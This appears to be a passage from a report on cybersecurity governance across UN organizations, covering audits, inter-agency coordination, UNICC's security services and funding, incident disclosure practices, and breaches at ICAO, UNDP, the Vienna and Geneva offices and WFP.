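Auditors nevertheless got results. UNESCO created a chief information security officer (CISO) post after an audit, and ICAO and UNFPA drew up multi-year improvement plans. The Secretariat greatly increased the share of staff who completed security training. External auditors had made security recommendations to 16 organizations, on subjects such as restoring lost data and controlling who can use a system. Many organizations objected that some recommendations ignored their lack of money and staff. The inspectors suggested showing drafts to the CISO first, which could make the advice more realistic, although auditors should be careful not to let the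 CISO remove embarrassing findings.

Several organizations went beyond audits and hired outside specialists to run penetration tests, and some periodically changed contractors to get a fresh view. One had the testers communicate with its own security operations centre during the exercise so that the defenders could learn from each step. The inspectors warned that contractors must be trustworthy because they may gain access to sensitive information.

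Governing bodies were often the least involved in cybersecurity, although they had the most authority. Few organizations had the explicit statement of acceptable risk that the inspectors wanted. An organization might state, for example, that email could fail for a day but that nobody must ever be able to alter inspection records. The CISO could then use the statement to justify a budget or refuse to approve a system. The inspectors singled out UNDP and WIPO for their well-developed methods of producing these statements.

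Fewer than half of the organizations reported regularly on cybersecurity to their governing bodies, and most of those that engaged closely with their governing bodies began doing so after a major attack. Management was more aware of the danger, as 24 of 27 organizations included cybersecurity in their official lists of risks and 20 rated the risk as high. However, audit committees complained that the planned responses often just described measures already in place, which let organizations report success without doing anything new.

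### The first two recommendations

The inspectors' first two recommendations were meant to bring governing bodies into the discussion. Executive heads were to report to these bodies by the end of 2022 on 10 areas, including staff, money, training, policies and links with physical security. The inspectors suggested that organizations share the sensitive parts of the reports carefully to avoid helping attackers.

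ITU accepted both recommendations. Its *JIU Reports on United Nations system-wide issues for 2020-2021* (2021), prepared for a working group of its governing council, listed both as "not started", with work planned for 2022 onwards. That was reasonable in November 2021, more than a year before the deadline. ITU would have had much to report, since the inspectors had found that it had no policy specifically on cybersecurity.

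This shows what ITU intended, but not whether it delivered the report or whether its council gave useful advice. There appears to be no public, system-wide count of how many organizations accepted or completed the recommendations. If organizations carried out the first recommendation at the usual rate for JIU recommendations, a little over half would have done so. The share could be higher because the task was only to write a report. The second recommendation is harder to judge because a governing body could "consider" a report briefly without requesting any action.

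### Audit findings since 2023

Later audits provide only a partial update. The UN Board of Auditors, the external auditor of the Secretariat and many UN funds and programmes, gave clean opinions on the 2023 accounts of all 18 entities covered in its *Concise summary of the principal findings, conclusions and recommendations* (2024). A clean opinion means that an organization's financial statements are reliable, and an organization with serious weaknesses in its network security can still receive one.

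The Board also makes recommendations on management. According to the United Nations (2025), the heads of the funds and programmes agreed with most of them. Agreement is a weak sign of progress, because an executive head can accept a recommendation immediately but take years to act on it.

The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), the Secretariat's internal auditor, plans its work around the main risks to the organization's priorities, according to its annual report for the year to June 2025 (OIOS, 2026). One of its 2026 audits covered the controls on a shared application, FSS, including those for information security. OIOS reported that more than 40 missions, offices and support centres use FSS, and that they recorded about 2.5 million transactions in it between January 2023 and April 2025. A weakness in FSS could affect far more people than one in a local office's database.

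OIOS normally publishes its audits 30 days after issuing them, but it keeps some confidential. For a 2025 audit of safety and security at the UN Office at Vienna, it disclosed only that it had made 10 important recommendations and no critical ones. Withholding the details is sensible if they would help an intruder, but outsiders then cannot tell what was missing or whether anyone has fixed it, and a lack of published findings is not evidence that an organization is safe.

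In January 2024, UNDP's internal auditors completed a review of the organization's compliance with ISO 27001 and found that nobody had decided what to do about a long-standing risk. They recommended that the ICT office choose a response with the official responsible for the risk. The recommendation was still open at the end of 2025, according to UNDP's *Recommendations unresolved for more than 18 months as of 31 December 2025* (2026).

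UNDP left a known risk without a decision for almost two years after its own auditors had pointed it out, although it was one of the better-organized bodies in 2021, with a matching policy for each control and a method for deciding how much risk to accept. The risk could be minor, since UNDP identified it only by number, as number 52. Such standards also usually allow an organization to formally accept a risk, which might require little more than a signature from someone with enough authority.

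## Inter-agency coordination and the shared computing centre

UN organizations have discussed a common cyber defence for more than 30 years. An inter-agency committee published security guidelines for the whole system in 1992, and Flores Callejas and colleagues found that a fair part of the advice still applied. The General Assembly called for closer coordination on ICT security in 2008, and in 2019 the Secretary-General stressed that the system needed to protect itself better. In 2021 the UN system still had no body responsible for building shared defences. ISSIG, the forum of security chiefs, could recommend shared projects but had no means of carrying them out. UNICC, the shared computing centre, had the staff and equipment but built only what its clients agreed to pay for.

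### The security chiefs' forum

ISSIG dates from 2011. Its members are the CISOs of the 31 organizations on the Chief Executives Board, and an organization without a CISO usually sends an ICT officer. The group holds an annual symposium, sets up temporary working groups and uses a messaging channel for day-to-day questions. About two thirds of the organizations told the inspectors that ISSIG promoted cooperation effectively, but only one third thought it was effective in getting action at higher levels.

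ISSIG's recommendations go first to the Digital and Technology Network, made up of the heads of ICT departments, and then to the High-level Committee on Management. The network endorsed most of the recommendations, but specific cybersecurity proposals rarely reached the committee. Security chiefs therefore depend on heads of ICT to pass on their advice at the system level, as most do in their own organizations.

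ISSIG's members also ranged from entry-level professionals to heads of departments, and a junior officer cannot promise that an organization will help pay for a joint project. The inspectors found little support for letting ISSIG report directly to the High-level Committee on Management, partly because the system already had so many committees. They accepted this but still wanted ISSIG to be able to set strategic direction for the whole system, though they did not specify how.

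### Why the joint projects failed

Around 2013, the network of ICT heads issued a plan for a computer incident response team, a group of specialists who would help UN organizations under attack. The organizations could not agree on how to fund the team, and it was never created. A system-wide coordination plan again called for such a team in 2014, but no organization mentioned the 2014 plan to the inspectors during their review.

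The network's records for 2017 include a request for a system-wide cybersecurity strategy, but nobody seems to have pursued it. The inspectors gave no specific reason, but a likely one is that nobody had formal responsibility for a common approach.

In 2018 and 2019, about 20 organizations took part in two pilot surveys of how mature their defences were. Repeating the survey every year would have given the system a benchmark for its overall exposure to attack. Senior managers did not support the idea, arguing that the organizations were too different for a collective assessment to have much value. Many were also unwilling to share their own assessments, even to produce a combined result.

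The managers' concern about secrecy is reasonable for a list of named organizations, which would show an attacker where to start. The concern is much weaker for combined results, as long as somebody can collect the answers safely. Organizations with advanced defences were the most supportive of joint efforts to raise standards, perhaps because they expected to compare well and stood to lose the most if another organization was poorly protected.

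The Information Security Special Interest Group (ISSIG) studied whether UN organizations could share a security operations centre (SOC). Its members disagreed about how to divide the cost, what the centre should cover and how it would work with the SOCs some organizations already had. They also had to decide whom it would help first if an attack hit many organizations at once. A large organization that paid most of the bill might expect priority, even if a small one with no specialists might need help more urgently.

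Even simpler forms of cooperation, such as joint training, had mixed results. ISSIG completed the core of a common training curriculum, and several organizations used the Secretariat's online course or had UNICC adapt material for them. Others objected that joint courses took so long to develop that they were soon out of date, and that a course acceptable to everyone would be too basic.

Many organizations also hired the same security companies, but each vetted and paid them separately. Twenty had signed an agreement to recognize one another's procurement procedures, yet only a handful said they benefited from such arrangements when buying security services. The inspectors warned that companies could charge UN organizations different prices for the same work. This failure looks the easiest to correct, because the organizations could compare prices without a new body or a common budget.

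Most of these projects failed over money or control, and few officials opposed cooperation in principle. Each executive head answers to one governing body, which expects its money to protect its own organization. A shared team may be cheaper for the whole system, but no single governing body is responsible for that saving.

### How UNICC is governed and paid

The United Nations, UNDP and WHO founded UNICC in 1971 to provide data processing. It still relies on WHO's legal framework to hire staff, sign contracts and spend money. By 2021 it had about 70 clients, including some outside the UN system, and its work had expanded to cloud computing, software development and cybersecurity.

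UNICC answers to a Management Committee, which had 41 members in 2021, one for each partner organization. The committee decides which services UNICC may develop and reviews the fees every year. Clients that are not partners can buy existing services but have no vote. Some committee members do not buy security services, so they may have little interest in approving new ones that other organizations need.

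An informal advisory group on security began work in 2020. Its members were the three organizations that paid UNICC the most for security services: UNDP, UNHCR and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). They can raise problems directly with UNICC's security chief, which should improve the services they use. The organizations with the least money, which may need different services, are not members.

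UNICC's funding model is cost recovery, meaning that client fees must cover all its costs and leave no surplus. A new service develops as follows:

1. Clients identify a need, and the Management Committee approves the service.
2. Interested clients pay for its development in advance, because UNICC has no research budget of its own.
3. Each organization decides whether to subscribe, since every service is optional.
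4. Subscribers pay fees that cover the running costs and a share of UNICC's administration.
5. As more organizations subscribe, the committee usually lowers the fee.

UNICC has little reason to build services nobody wants, and its clients can see fairly clearly what they are paying for. However, an organization may be unable to afford a service until many others have joined.

Suppose a service costs $1.2 million a year however many clients it has, and all clients pay the same fee. Four clients would pay $300,000 each, and 12 would pay $100,000 each. If the service has four clients and eight other organizations want it but can afford only $100,000 each, the first to join would lower the fee to $240,000, which is still too much. So none of the eight joins, although all of them could afford the service if they joined together.

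Donor money could solve this problem by making the service affordable to all 12 organizations. UNICC could charge each organization $100,000 a year from the start. The first four clients would pay $400,000, and the donor would cover the other $800,000. If four more organizations joined in the second year, the donor's share would fall to $400,000. If the last four joined in the third year, fees would cover the full cost and the donor could stop paying, having contributed $1.2 million in total.

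In theory, the clients could manage without a donor. The first four could keep paying more while each newcomer paid $100,000, and each of their fees would fall by $25,000 whenever another organization joined. But until all eight had joined, the first four would be paying more than the newcomers for the same service, and every organization would have a reason to claim that it could afford only the lower fee.

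The calculation also assumes that new clients add nothing to the cost. If the service instead cost $960,000 a year to maintain, plus $60,000 for each client, serving four clients would still cost $1.2 million, but serving 12 would cost $1.68 million, or $140,000 each. If each of the 12 paid a fee of $100,000, a donor would have to pay the remaining $480,000 every year.

A temporary grant is more likely to work for threat intelligence than for a security operations centre (SOC). Analysts can send the same warning to 12 organizations at almost the same cost as to four. A SOC costs more per client because every new network produces more alerts for someone to check.

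### What the organizations bought

This difference in costs may partly explain which of UNICC's 13 security services were popular in 2021. For seven of those services, the table shows how many of the 28 organizations subject to JIU reviews were using or had used each one, according to Flores Callejas and colleagues.

| UNICC service | Current clients, January 2021 | Past clients |
|---|---:|---:|
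| Threat intelligence | 17 | 0 |
| Electronic signatures | 14 | 0 |
| Security awareness | 7 | 3 |
| CISO and governance support | 6 | 5 |
| Incident response | 4 | 7 |
| Common SOC | 4 | 1 |
| Penetration testing | 3 | 4 |

Some past clients had simply completed a project, so these figures do not show how many left because they were unhappy. Organizations may also have avoided the common SOC because they had their own or did not want outsiders to see their data.

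Security services provided only 6.1 per cent of UNICC's funding in January 2021. Twenty of the 28 organizations, including the IAEA, had bought at least one of these services, but the Secretariat had not. It sat on UNICC's Management Committee and could vote on security services that it did not use. Its decision not to buy them probably kept fees higher for the other clients, since UNICC divided its costs among fewer organizations.

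### Is UNICC a good provider?

Clients' opinions of UNICC's security services ranged from "very satisfied" to "very dissatisfied", and about as many organizations were severely critical as highly appreciative. The inspectors found no clear link between these opinions and an organization's size or maturity. Some of the criticism may have been out of date. For example, UNICC made clients buy certain services as a package until 2019, even if they needed only one.

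Supporters valued UNICC because it knew the UN and followed the same administrative rules. It also made no profit and could compare attacks on different clients, unlike a company serving only one of them. Critics thought that private companies had better tools and expertise and often charged less. Some also found UNICC's fees hard to understand. UNICC acknowledged that it could not compete with the private sector.

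The inspectors suggested that UNICC could instead negotiate with companies on behalf of UN organizations. This seems a good use of its strengths, because negotiating for many clients depends more on knowing their needs than on having the best technology. The inspectors also suggested an independent assessment of UNICC's security services.

UNICC told the inspectors that it was a neutral broker acting in the interest of the whole system. It makes no profit, which supports this claim, but it depends on fees to pay its staff and so has a reason to want more clients. According to the Joint Inspection Unit, UNICC's CISO was also UNFPA's CISO in November 2021. Someone who holds both posts may have to advise UNFPA on whether to buy services from UNICC.

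Some officials wanted to require all UN organizations to use UNICC's security services. This would solve the problem in the example above, because all 12 organizations would join at once and pay $100,000 each. It could also bring small organizations up to a reasonable standard more quickly.

The inspectors opposed making use of UNICC compulsory because it would stop organizations from choosing what suited them and would give UNICC an artificial monopoly. Clients could not leave if the service were poor. An intruder who broke into a compulsory provider might also gain a route into every organization in the system. A compulsory minimum standard, which organizations could meet with any competent provider, would avoid most of these problems, though the poorest organizations would still need help paying for it.

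The JIU's inspectors asked organizations to reconsider UNICC's services and judge each on its merits. UNICC overstates this in its service catalogue, where it tells potential clients that the JIU "has recommended UNICC services".

### Two forums for the same people

ISSIG knows what the organizations need and UNICC can build it, but UNICC attends ISSIG's meetings as an observer and can neither vote nor propose items for discussion. UNICC told the inspectors that it could not promote its services there or ask directly for feedback on them. Some officials understandably saw UNICC as a vendor, because it was selling services to the organizations at the meetings.

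In 2019, UNICC started its own Common Secure Conference, where its security clients could exchange information and comment on its services. Participants praised the event, but the inspectors worried that it duplicated ISSIG's work and was mainly open to paying clients. UNICC's *Embracing AI in Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that more than 100 security professionals from 41 UN organizations attended the October 2025 conference, alongside companies such as Google and CrowdStrike.

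Flores Callejas and colleagues wanted ISSIG to identify the most useful shared projects and UNICC to work more closely with it on building them. They did not propose giving ISSIG authority over UNICC, and they thought UNICC's existing mandate was broad enough, so closer cooperation would depend largely on goodwill. Their main attempt to change the incentives was the proposed trust fund, which could pay for projects that no group of clients was ready to finance.

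The Joint Inspection Unit's inspectors considered placing the proposed fund with the secretariat of the Chief Executives Board, where ISSIG could have advised on its use. They chose UNICC because it would develop the services and needed to track the spending day to day. To prevent UNICC's largest clients from dominating the fund, they proposed separate governance rules and suggested consulting the inter-agency bodies.

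### The chief executives' response

In June 2022, the Secretary-General sent the General Assembly comments from the organizations' heads. The heads supported the recommendations and welcomed the idea of a basic level of protection for the whole system, according to the United Nations, but did not commit to setting one. They also said that organizations would need more money to improve their own security and work with UNICC.

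The organizations' heads thought the trust fund could help smaller organizations, but some had reservations. Agencies that ran digital aid programmes with private partners wanted member states to keep supporting those programmes directly, including their security. Some of UNICC's member organizations wanted to discuss the fund's governance and spending before anyone finalized a proposal. Despite supporting the fund, organizations still competed for donors' money and disagreed over who should control it.

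The fifth recommendation, a call for a report on bringing physical security and cybersecurity closer together, met more resistance. The UN Department of Safety and Security has protected staff and buildings across the system since 2004, but its mandate does not mention cybersecurity. In 2021 its policy manual had a heading for information security with no text beneath it, and the department doubted that the chapter was needed. The inspectors wanted the department to work more closely with the people responsible for cybersecurity, not to take over their work.

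The heads replied that the Secretariat had already begun to bring cybersecurity and physical security closer together. Its ICT office and the Department of Safety and Security belonged to a network that responded to "hybrid" attacks, in which an attack on computers or equipment also endangers people or premises. In such cases, the two offices would assess the risks together, but the ICT office would lead and the department would use its resources only for physical security. Some organizations also wanted a clear statement that physical security units must not absorb cybersecurity.

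This arrangement is much narrower than WIPO's combined post. It would help if, for example, someone disabled the locks and cameras at a UN office through its network. It might not apply if an insider copied confidential files, because nobody's physical safety would be at risk.

It is unclear whether the Secretary-General submitted the separate report that the inspectors had requested. In a December 2023 resolution, the General Assembly asked him to implement the review's relevant recommendations and invited the other executive heads to do the same, "as appropriate". The fourth recommendation had proposed that the Assembly ask member states to contribute to the trust fund, but the passage that UNICC (2024) quotes from the resolution does not include this request.

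### The cybersecurity fund

UNICC created the fund and opened a separate account for contributions in 2022, within the inspectors' deadline, but launched it publicly only in April 2024, at an event co-hosted with Switzerland (UNICC, 2024). The fund had a preliminary target of $30 million and an initial funding period of two years.

Luxembourg became the fund's first donor in July 2024. It promised €2.5 million over the five years from 2024 to 2028 (UNICC, 2024). If it pays in equal instalments, the fund will receive €1 million in the first two years, less than 4 per cent of the target. UNICC's *Biennial Report 2024-2025* (2026) adds that Spain made a pledge in 2025 but does not give the amount. Unless Spain's pledge was very large or other donors have since joined, the fund remains far from its target.

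Both countries have other ties to UNICC. Luxembourg made its pledge as part of an agreement to work towards a UNICC data centre there, and more than half of UNICC's staff work in Valencia, Spain. This suggests that countries may be more willing to pay for shared security if some of the work is done on their territory.

UNICC planned to spend the money on cheaper threat intelligence, an emergency response team for the whole system, data protection and research. The response team revives a project that had failed about a decade earlier because the organizations could not agree how to fund it. Donors could pay to set up the team, but specialists on permanent call need salaries every year, so the organizations may eventually disagree again about who should pay.

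The planned governance may also preserve the gap between UNICC and ISSIG. The fund's first committee was to consist of donors and representatives of UNICC's governance bodies, including the chair of its Management Committee. The plan included no seat for ISSIG, whose members are the officials who would have to use the new services. UNICC promised to consult UN organizations every two years, but under the Management Committee's supervision. At first, only governments could contribute to the fund, because UNICC buys from private companies and wanted to avoid a conflict of interest.

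UNICC also argued that governments waste money by paying for separate defences at individual agencies. This is persuasive for threat intelligence, since every agency can use much of the same information, but less so for staff, since each agency still needs people with time to act on UNICC's warnings.

### UNICC since the review

UNICC has grown since the inspectors' review, from about 70 partners and clients in 2021 to 136 in 2025. Its budget was $260.1 million for 2024–25, and it expected about $270 million for 2026–27, an increase of roughly 4 per cent before inflation. The Secretariat was one of its 10 largest payers in both 2024 and 2025, though UNICC does not specify whether those payments covered security services.

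The 2018 estimate implied that the whole UN system spends less than $6.8 million a year on security, which is almost certainly too low today. Based on UNICC's budget for 2024–25, its clients would have paid about $7.9 million a year for security if it still provided 6.1 per cent of the centre's funding. The true figure is probably higher, because UNICC reported that use of its security services had risen by 500 per cent in four years. Some of this money comes from clients outside the UN system, but the fees are only part of what UN organizations spend on security.

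UNICC's catalogue now lists 20 security services, up from 13 in 2021. About 60 UN entities were using its threat intelligence by April 2024. Its security operations centre operates around the clock, and in 2025 UNICC monitored more than 120,000 user accounts and 100,000 devices. The biennial report gives UNICC's security coverage as more than 70 UN entities, but also gives 48 "UN organizations protected" in 2025, perhaps because it counts some smaller entities separately.

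In 2024, UNICC claimed more than 200 cybersecurity practitioners, at least 10 times as many as any other UN body. If this is accurate, few UN organizations could match its expertise on their own. UNICC also depends heavily on temporary help. In 2025, 317 of its 687 personnel were consultants. An AI inspectorate that bought its services would need to know which of these people could see its data and who had vetted them.

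In UNICC's 2025 survey, 94 per cent of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied with its security services. This is much better than in 2021, when opinions were divided, and suggests that the services have improved. However, UNICC ran the survey itself, and organizations that had stopped using its services may not have taken part. An independent assessment like the one the inspectors suggested would be stronger evidence, particularly if it tested how quickly UNICC's analysts noticed a skilled intruder.

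## How incidents are counted, disclosed and shared

UNICC can warn one organization about an attack on another only if the victim has noticed the attack, recorded it and passed on the details. In 2021, UN organizations did not notice some attacks, did not record others, and did not pass on details of some they had recorded. Much of what they did record also never reached their governing bodies, the police or the people whose data the attackers had taken.

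### What the organizations count

Flores Callejas and colleagues found that the organizations had no common method for recording incidents. The organizations' totals therefore depend heavily on how each one defines an incident. If a fraudster sends the same email to 500 employees and three of them type in their passwords, one organization might record 500 attacks, another three stolen accounts and another a single incident.

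Better monitoring also raises the count. Suppose an organization records 10 incidents one year, buys a new monitoring system and records 40 the next. Attacks may have increased, or the new system may be detecting incidents that the organization used to miss. If the governing body treats the increase as a failure, officials have a reason to stop looking for incidents.

The inspectors consulted figures from several sources that showed an exponential rise in attacks over five years, and the organizations were averting thousands of incidents a month. These numbers mostly measure attackers' efforts. The number and duration of successful intrusions would be more useful to know but are much harder to measure. The inspectors noted that an intrusion that starts by deceiving an employee can go unnoticed for years.

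In the questionnaire, organizations reported that attacks on users, such as phishing, and attacks on infrastructure, such as malicious software, were by far the most common causes of incidents over the previous five years. Human error was a smaller problem, and failures by outside suppliers were rare. More than two thirds of the organizations saw a sharp increase in threats during the pandemic, when criminals sent emails about COVID-19 and built fake websites that spread malicious software. With some exceptions, ransomware had not affected the UN system, and no organization reported an attack on connected equipment such as lifts or ventilation.

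These categories do not easily cover an attack that changes a record without disrupting anything. In their *Management letter on securing the integrity of documents, records and archives*, Flores Callejas and Lozinskiy (2021) warned that someone could secretly alter a treaty, a voting record or a list of participants. They had received indications that this was "a real threat", and organizations confirmed that they had encountered such difficulties. The letter gives no examples or number of cases, so it does not establish the size of the problem.

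An organization can detect such changes by storing a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, and later checking that the file still produces the same code. It has to store the checksum where an intruder cannot also replace it. An AI inspectorate would need to treat every unexplained mismatch as an incident, even if all its computers were working normally.

### Minor damage from major attacks

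The organizations rated the damage from past incidents by type, including financial, political and physical damage, and mostly chose "minor" or "insignificant". They gave data leaks the highest ratings, followed by political and reputational damage, but only one or two organizations rated any of these as "major" and none chose "severe". Fraudulent transfers had cost only small amounts.

Yet 11 organizations told the inspectors that they had recently suffered at least one major attack that affected their operations. Most of them must have judged the damage to be less than major. They could be right, since a two-day email outage could be a crisis for the ICT department but only a nuisance for everyone else. But they may also have rated only the damage they could see, and stolen data can harm people years later.

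The figure of 11 is a minimum because the inspectors knew of other organizations that had suffered publicly known attacks but did not mention them in the review. Organizations that leave out publicly known attacks are unlikely to report those that have stayed secret.

Even the minimum of 11 victims implies a fairly high rate. If "recently" means the previous five years and all 27 organizations answered, each organization had about a 10 per cent chance a year of becoming a victim. This estimate is rough because the inspectors did not define the period, and some major attacks may have only blocked a website without letting anyone in.

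### Why officials keep quiet

Flores Callejas and colleagues suspected that some organizations played down their incidents, deliberately or not. UN organizations report on their own performance to the states that fund them, and officials are well aware that money depends on those reports. Admitting a breach may look like admitting bad management. Organizations also have a legitimate reason to withhold details, since a detailed account of an attack can show the next attacker which weaknesses to try.

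Organizations did not systematically tell their governing bodies about incidents, and few had decided in advance when to do so. Officials usually considered how serious the incident was, whether it affected operations or negotiations between states, and whether it was likely to become public. The last consideration is understandable, but it makes governing bodies less likely to hear about intrusions they could not learn about in any other way.

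Disclosure is difficult to time. If managers tell the governing body as soon as they discover an intruder, word may leak and the intruder may hide or destroy evidence. If they wait until they have repaired everything, delegates may wonder what else they have concealed. The security experts whom the inspectors interviewed favoured telling the governing body once the organization understands the incident but before it has finished the repairs. Organizations that had been open with their governing bodies advised others not to be afraid of doing the same.

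The inspectors wanted organizations to write the reporting procedure before an incident, including what would trigger a report and who would take each step. They also suggested that governing bodies agree on their own rules for handling these reports, because a state on the governing body may be behind an attack. Without such rules, managers would have to decide during a crisis whether to brief a suspected state along with the other members.

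### Who did it, and whether to call the police

Many officials saw little point in working out who had attacked their organizations. Attackers can route their traffic through other people's computers or fake its origin, and some criminal groups carry out attacks for paying customers. An investigation is expensive, and even if it stopped one attacker, others would follow. These officials preferred to spend the money on preventing and detecting attacks.

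That choice is sensible for an agency that mainly needs to restore its systems, but it would suit an AI inspectorate less well. If an inspected state broke into the inspectorate's network, the intrusion would be evidence about how the state was treating the agreement, and the inspectorate would also need to know which findings the intruder might have read or changed.

About a third of the organizations (roughly nine) said they reported incidents to national law enforcement, but few did so routinely. Most that had dealt with national authorities decided case by case whether to approach them. They did so only after a significant attack that could affect the host country or damage the organization's reputation, and often through informal contacts.

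Several things discouraged UN organizations from reporting incidents to national authorities. Security staff often misunderstood how the UN's legal immunities affected cooperation. Organizations have no duty to report incidents or hand over sensitive data, but they may cooperate voluntarily when this does not threaten their independence. Some countries also lacked the skills to investigate, and an investigation could expose confidential information or interrupt the organization's work. Some officials admitted they had not thought of reporting.

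Cases involving the organizations' own staff rarely reached national authorities either. In 2007, the UN began publishing figures on the staff misconduct cases that its legal office referred to states for investigation. By the time of the 2021 review, only one of those cases had involved a breach of information security. Such breaches may be rare, but organizations will also have few cases to refer if they seldom find out who was responsible.

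In the organizations with the most established practice, several offices contributed to the decision on whether to approach the host state. The department under attack assessed the harm, the lawyers advised on immunities, and the ICT or security staff supplied the technical evidence. Senior management then made the decision, and any approach normally went through the state's diplomatic mission. This process weighs the risks well, but it is slow when the organization needs help with an intruder who is still inside the network.

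A national agency that discovered an attack connected to the UN might not know which organization it concerned or whom to call. Some interviewees told the inspectors that governments often had such intelligence ready to share, and that organizations had missed chances to defend themselves because it never reached anyone who could use it.

Under the UN's physical security manual, the UN official responsible for security in a country asks the government during a crisis to name a contact with the authority to coordinate help. The inspectors suggested exploring something similar for cyberattacks and asked the High-level Committee on Management to consider a common approach to national authorities. UNICC offered to collect and pass on incident information for the whole system if the organizations gave it that role.

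A single contact point for incoming warnings seems the easiest part of this to agree on, because receiving a warning doesn't expose an organization's secrets, as reporting an attack may. The contact point would still need someone on duty who could tell whether a list of suspicious internet addresses mattered and who knew which organization to alert.

### Sharing incidents through UNICC

At a special session on cybersecurity in October 2020, UNICC's Management Committee asked all partner organizations and clients to share threat intelligence and information about their incidents, either under their own names or anonymously. UNICC's analysts would study the reports and share the results with the rest of the UN system. The inspectors welcomed the decision but learned that not all organizations had implemented it yet.

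They did not give a specific reason. The decision was only a request, and an organization that reports an incident takes a risk for the benefit of others. Its own network gains nothing unless the others report too. Anonymity reduces the risk but may not remove it, since an attack on a system for registering refugees, for example, would point to very few agencies.

Most organizations told the inspectors that threat intelligence was a suitable area for closer cooperation. They were most willing to share indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the internet address an intruder used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Some also wanted to exchange details of how victims had responded and recovered, but others objected because such details could reveal their defences.

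An anonymous report is enough for many purposes. If UNICC sends out the fingerprint of a malicious file, every client can search for that file without knowing which organization reported it. But if an intruder has stolen an account that works in two organizations, the second organization needs to know which partner was affected so it can block that account. UNICC could send everyone a general warning and name the victim only to organizations directly connected to it. The inspectors thought formal information-sharing agreements could provide safeguards for such exchanges.

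UNICC's warnings now reach many more organizations than in 2021, but there appears to be no public figure for how many send UNICC details of their own incidents, or how quickly. The number of subscribers therefore does not measure how often affected organizations share information that could warn others.

### The risk from other people's networks

One organization's silence about an intrusion can matter to another, because an intrusion somewhere in the system can be likely even when each organization's own risk is low. If each of 28 organizations has an independent 5 per cent chance of an intrusion in a given year, the chance that all 28 escape is 0.95^28, or about 24 per cent. The chance of at least one intrusion is therefore about 76 per cent.

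Suppose one of the 28 organizations is much better defended and has only a 1 per cent chance of a direct intrusion. It is connected to the other 27, and an intruder in any of them has a 10 per cent chance of crossing over, so each neighbour adds a risk of 0.5 per cent (5 per cent of 10 per cent). The chance of escaping both direct and indirect intrusions is 0.99 × 0.995²⁷, or about 86.5 per cent. The organization's total risk is therefore about 13.5 per cent, more than 13 times its direct risk.

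The following table shows how this risk changes if one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Yearly risk to the well-defended organization |
|---|---:|
| Original example | 13.5% |
| Its direct risk falls from 1% to zero | 12.7% |
| The chance of crossing over falls from 10% to 5% | 7.5% |
| It has connections to 5 organizations instead of 27 | 3.5% |

Under these assumptions, perfecting the organization's outer defences would reduce its risk by less than one percentage point. Stopping half of the intruders who try to enter through connected organizations would reduce it far more, and prompt warnings from those organizations could help. Cutting unnecessary connections would reduce the risk further still, and would not depend on other organizations disclosing incidents honestly.

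The percentages are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Organizations use much of the same software, so one flaw may expose many of them at once. In the most extreme case, a single event with a 5 per cent chance of happening each year would let intruders into all 27 neighbours together. The well-defended organization's risk would then be about 5.7 per cent. This is lower than in the original example because in most years intruders would not get into any of the neighbours. In a year when they did, an intruder would almost certainly reach the well-defended organization through one of them.

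The example also assumes that every neighbour is equally well connected and that intruders never cross through a third organization. Nobody has published the data needed to replace these assumptions with measurements. The organizations would have to share both their incident records and a map of their connections.

### State and criminal attacks on ICAO and UNDP

The 2016 intrusion at ICAO, the civil aviation agency in Montreal, is the best-known case with a suspected state connection. An analyst at Lockheed Martin, the US defence company, warned ICAO in November 2016 that attackers were using its website to infect visitors. The public learned of the attack only in February 2019, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that the intruders had gained control of administrators' accounts, which could have given them access to staff and medical records. CBC linked the attack to Emissary Panda,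 a group with suspected ties to the Chinese government, and reported that ICAO officials had tried to cover it up.

In two later cases, the thieves themselves drew attention to the theft. On 27 March 2024, UNDP received a warning that an extortionist had stolen staff and procurement data from computers in Copenhagen. The ransomware group 8Base claimed the theft, and UNDP disclosed the breach in April. In January 2025, someone using the name Natohub offered ICAO documents on a criminal forum. Within days, ICAO confirmed that the documents included about 42,000 records from job applications made between 2016 and 2024. Neither organization explained publicly how the thieves had got in.

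Criminals who want a ransom or a buyer have to reveal what they have stolen, while a state service that wants to keep reading an organization's files has reason to stay hidden. Publicly known cases are therefore likely to make criminals look more important, relative to states, than they are.

### The 2019 intrusion in Geneva and Vienna

In July 2019, attackers broke into a server at the UN Office at Vienna through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, according to Help Net Security's *UN hacked* (2020). Microsoft had released a fix months earlier, but the UN had not installed it, according to TechSpot's *Report reveals hackers infiltrated UN servers in Geneva and Vienna last year*. The attackers probably got in through an anti-corruption tracker belonging to the UN's drugs and crime office.

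The intruders spread from Vienna to Geneva, where 33 of the 42 servers they targeted were located, according to press reports collected in Sophos' *UN hacked via unpatched SharePoint server*. They also compromised the systems that control who can log in at the UN offices in Vienna and Geneva and at the UN human rights office in Geneva. All three offices belong to the Secretariat, so this is not a clear case of intruders crossing between independent agencies, but it shows how an old flaw in a minor application in one city can expose much larger systems in another.

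The UN confirmed that the compromised information included staff records, health insurance details and commercial contracts, according to Insurance Business' *United Nations offices sustain massive cyberattack*. The full extent is uncertain because the intruders erased system logs, the records of computer activity. An official told the Associated Press that nothing at the human rights office had been compromised, but this is difficult to check without complete logs.

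Officials discovered the intrusion in August, about a month after it began, and the Geneva office issued a confidential internal alert on 20 September, according to SC Media's *United Nations withheld news of systems hack in European offices*. The UN told the technical teams and the heads of the Geneva and Vienna offices about the intrusion. It asked staff to change their passwords but did not tell them that someone might have taken their personal data, including health insurance details.

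The public learned about the intrusion on 29 January 2020, roughly five months after its discovery, because The New Humanitarian, a news organization formerly part of the UN, had obtained an internal document. The UN's spokesperson then said the offices had stayed silent because they could not determine the "exact nature and scope of the incident", as quoted in Silicon UK's *United Nations Covered Up Hack*. Under that rule, an intruder can prevent victims from being told by erasing the logs needed to determine the scope. The offices could have told staff what they knew and which questions were still open.

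The attacker remains unidentified. ITPro's *United Nations hit by possible state-sponsored attack* reported that the operation was sophisticated enough to suggest a state, and a statement quoted by Sophos called it "a well-resourced attack". The erased logs are consistent with a state attacker, but skilled criminals also erase logs. Breaking in took much less skill, because the flaw was public and a patch was available.

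### The 2026 breach of Gaza aid data

On 14 May 2026, someone gained access to the World Food Programme's self-registration application for Palestine, which people in Gaza use to apply for food and cash. The breach exposed names, identity numbers, phone numbers and locations from about 600,000 households, according to Bir (2026). The agency counted more than two million people registered through the application, so the breach may have covered nearly all of them.

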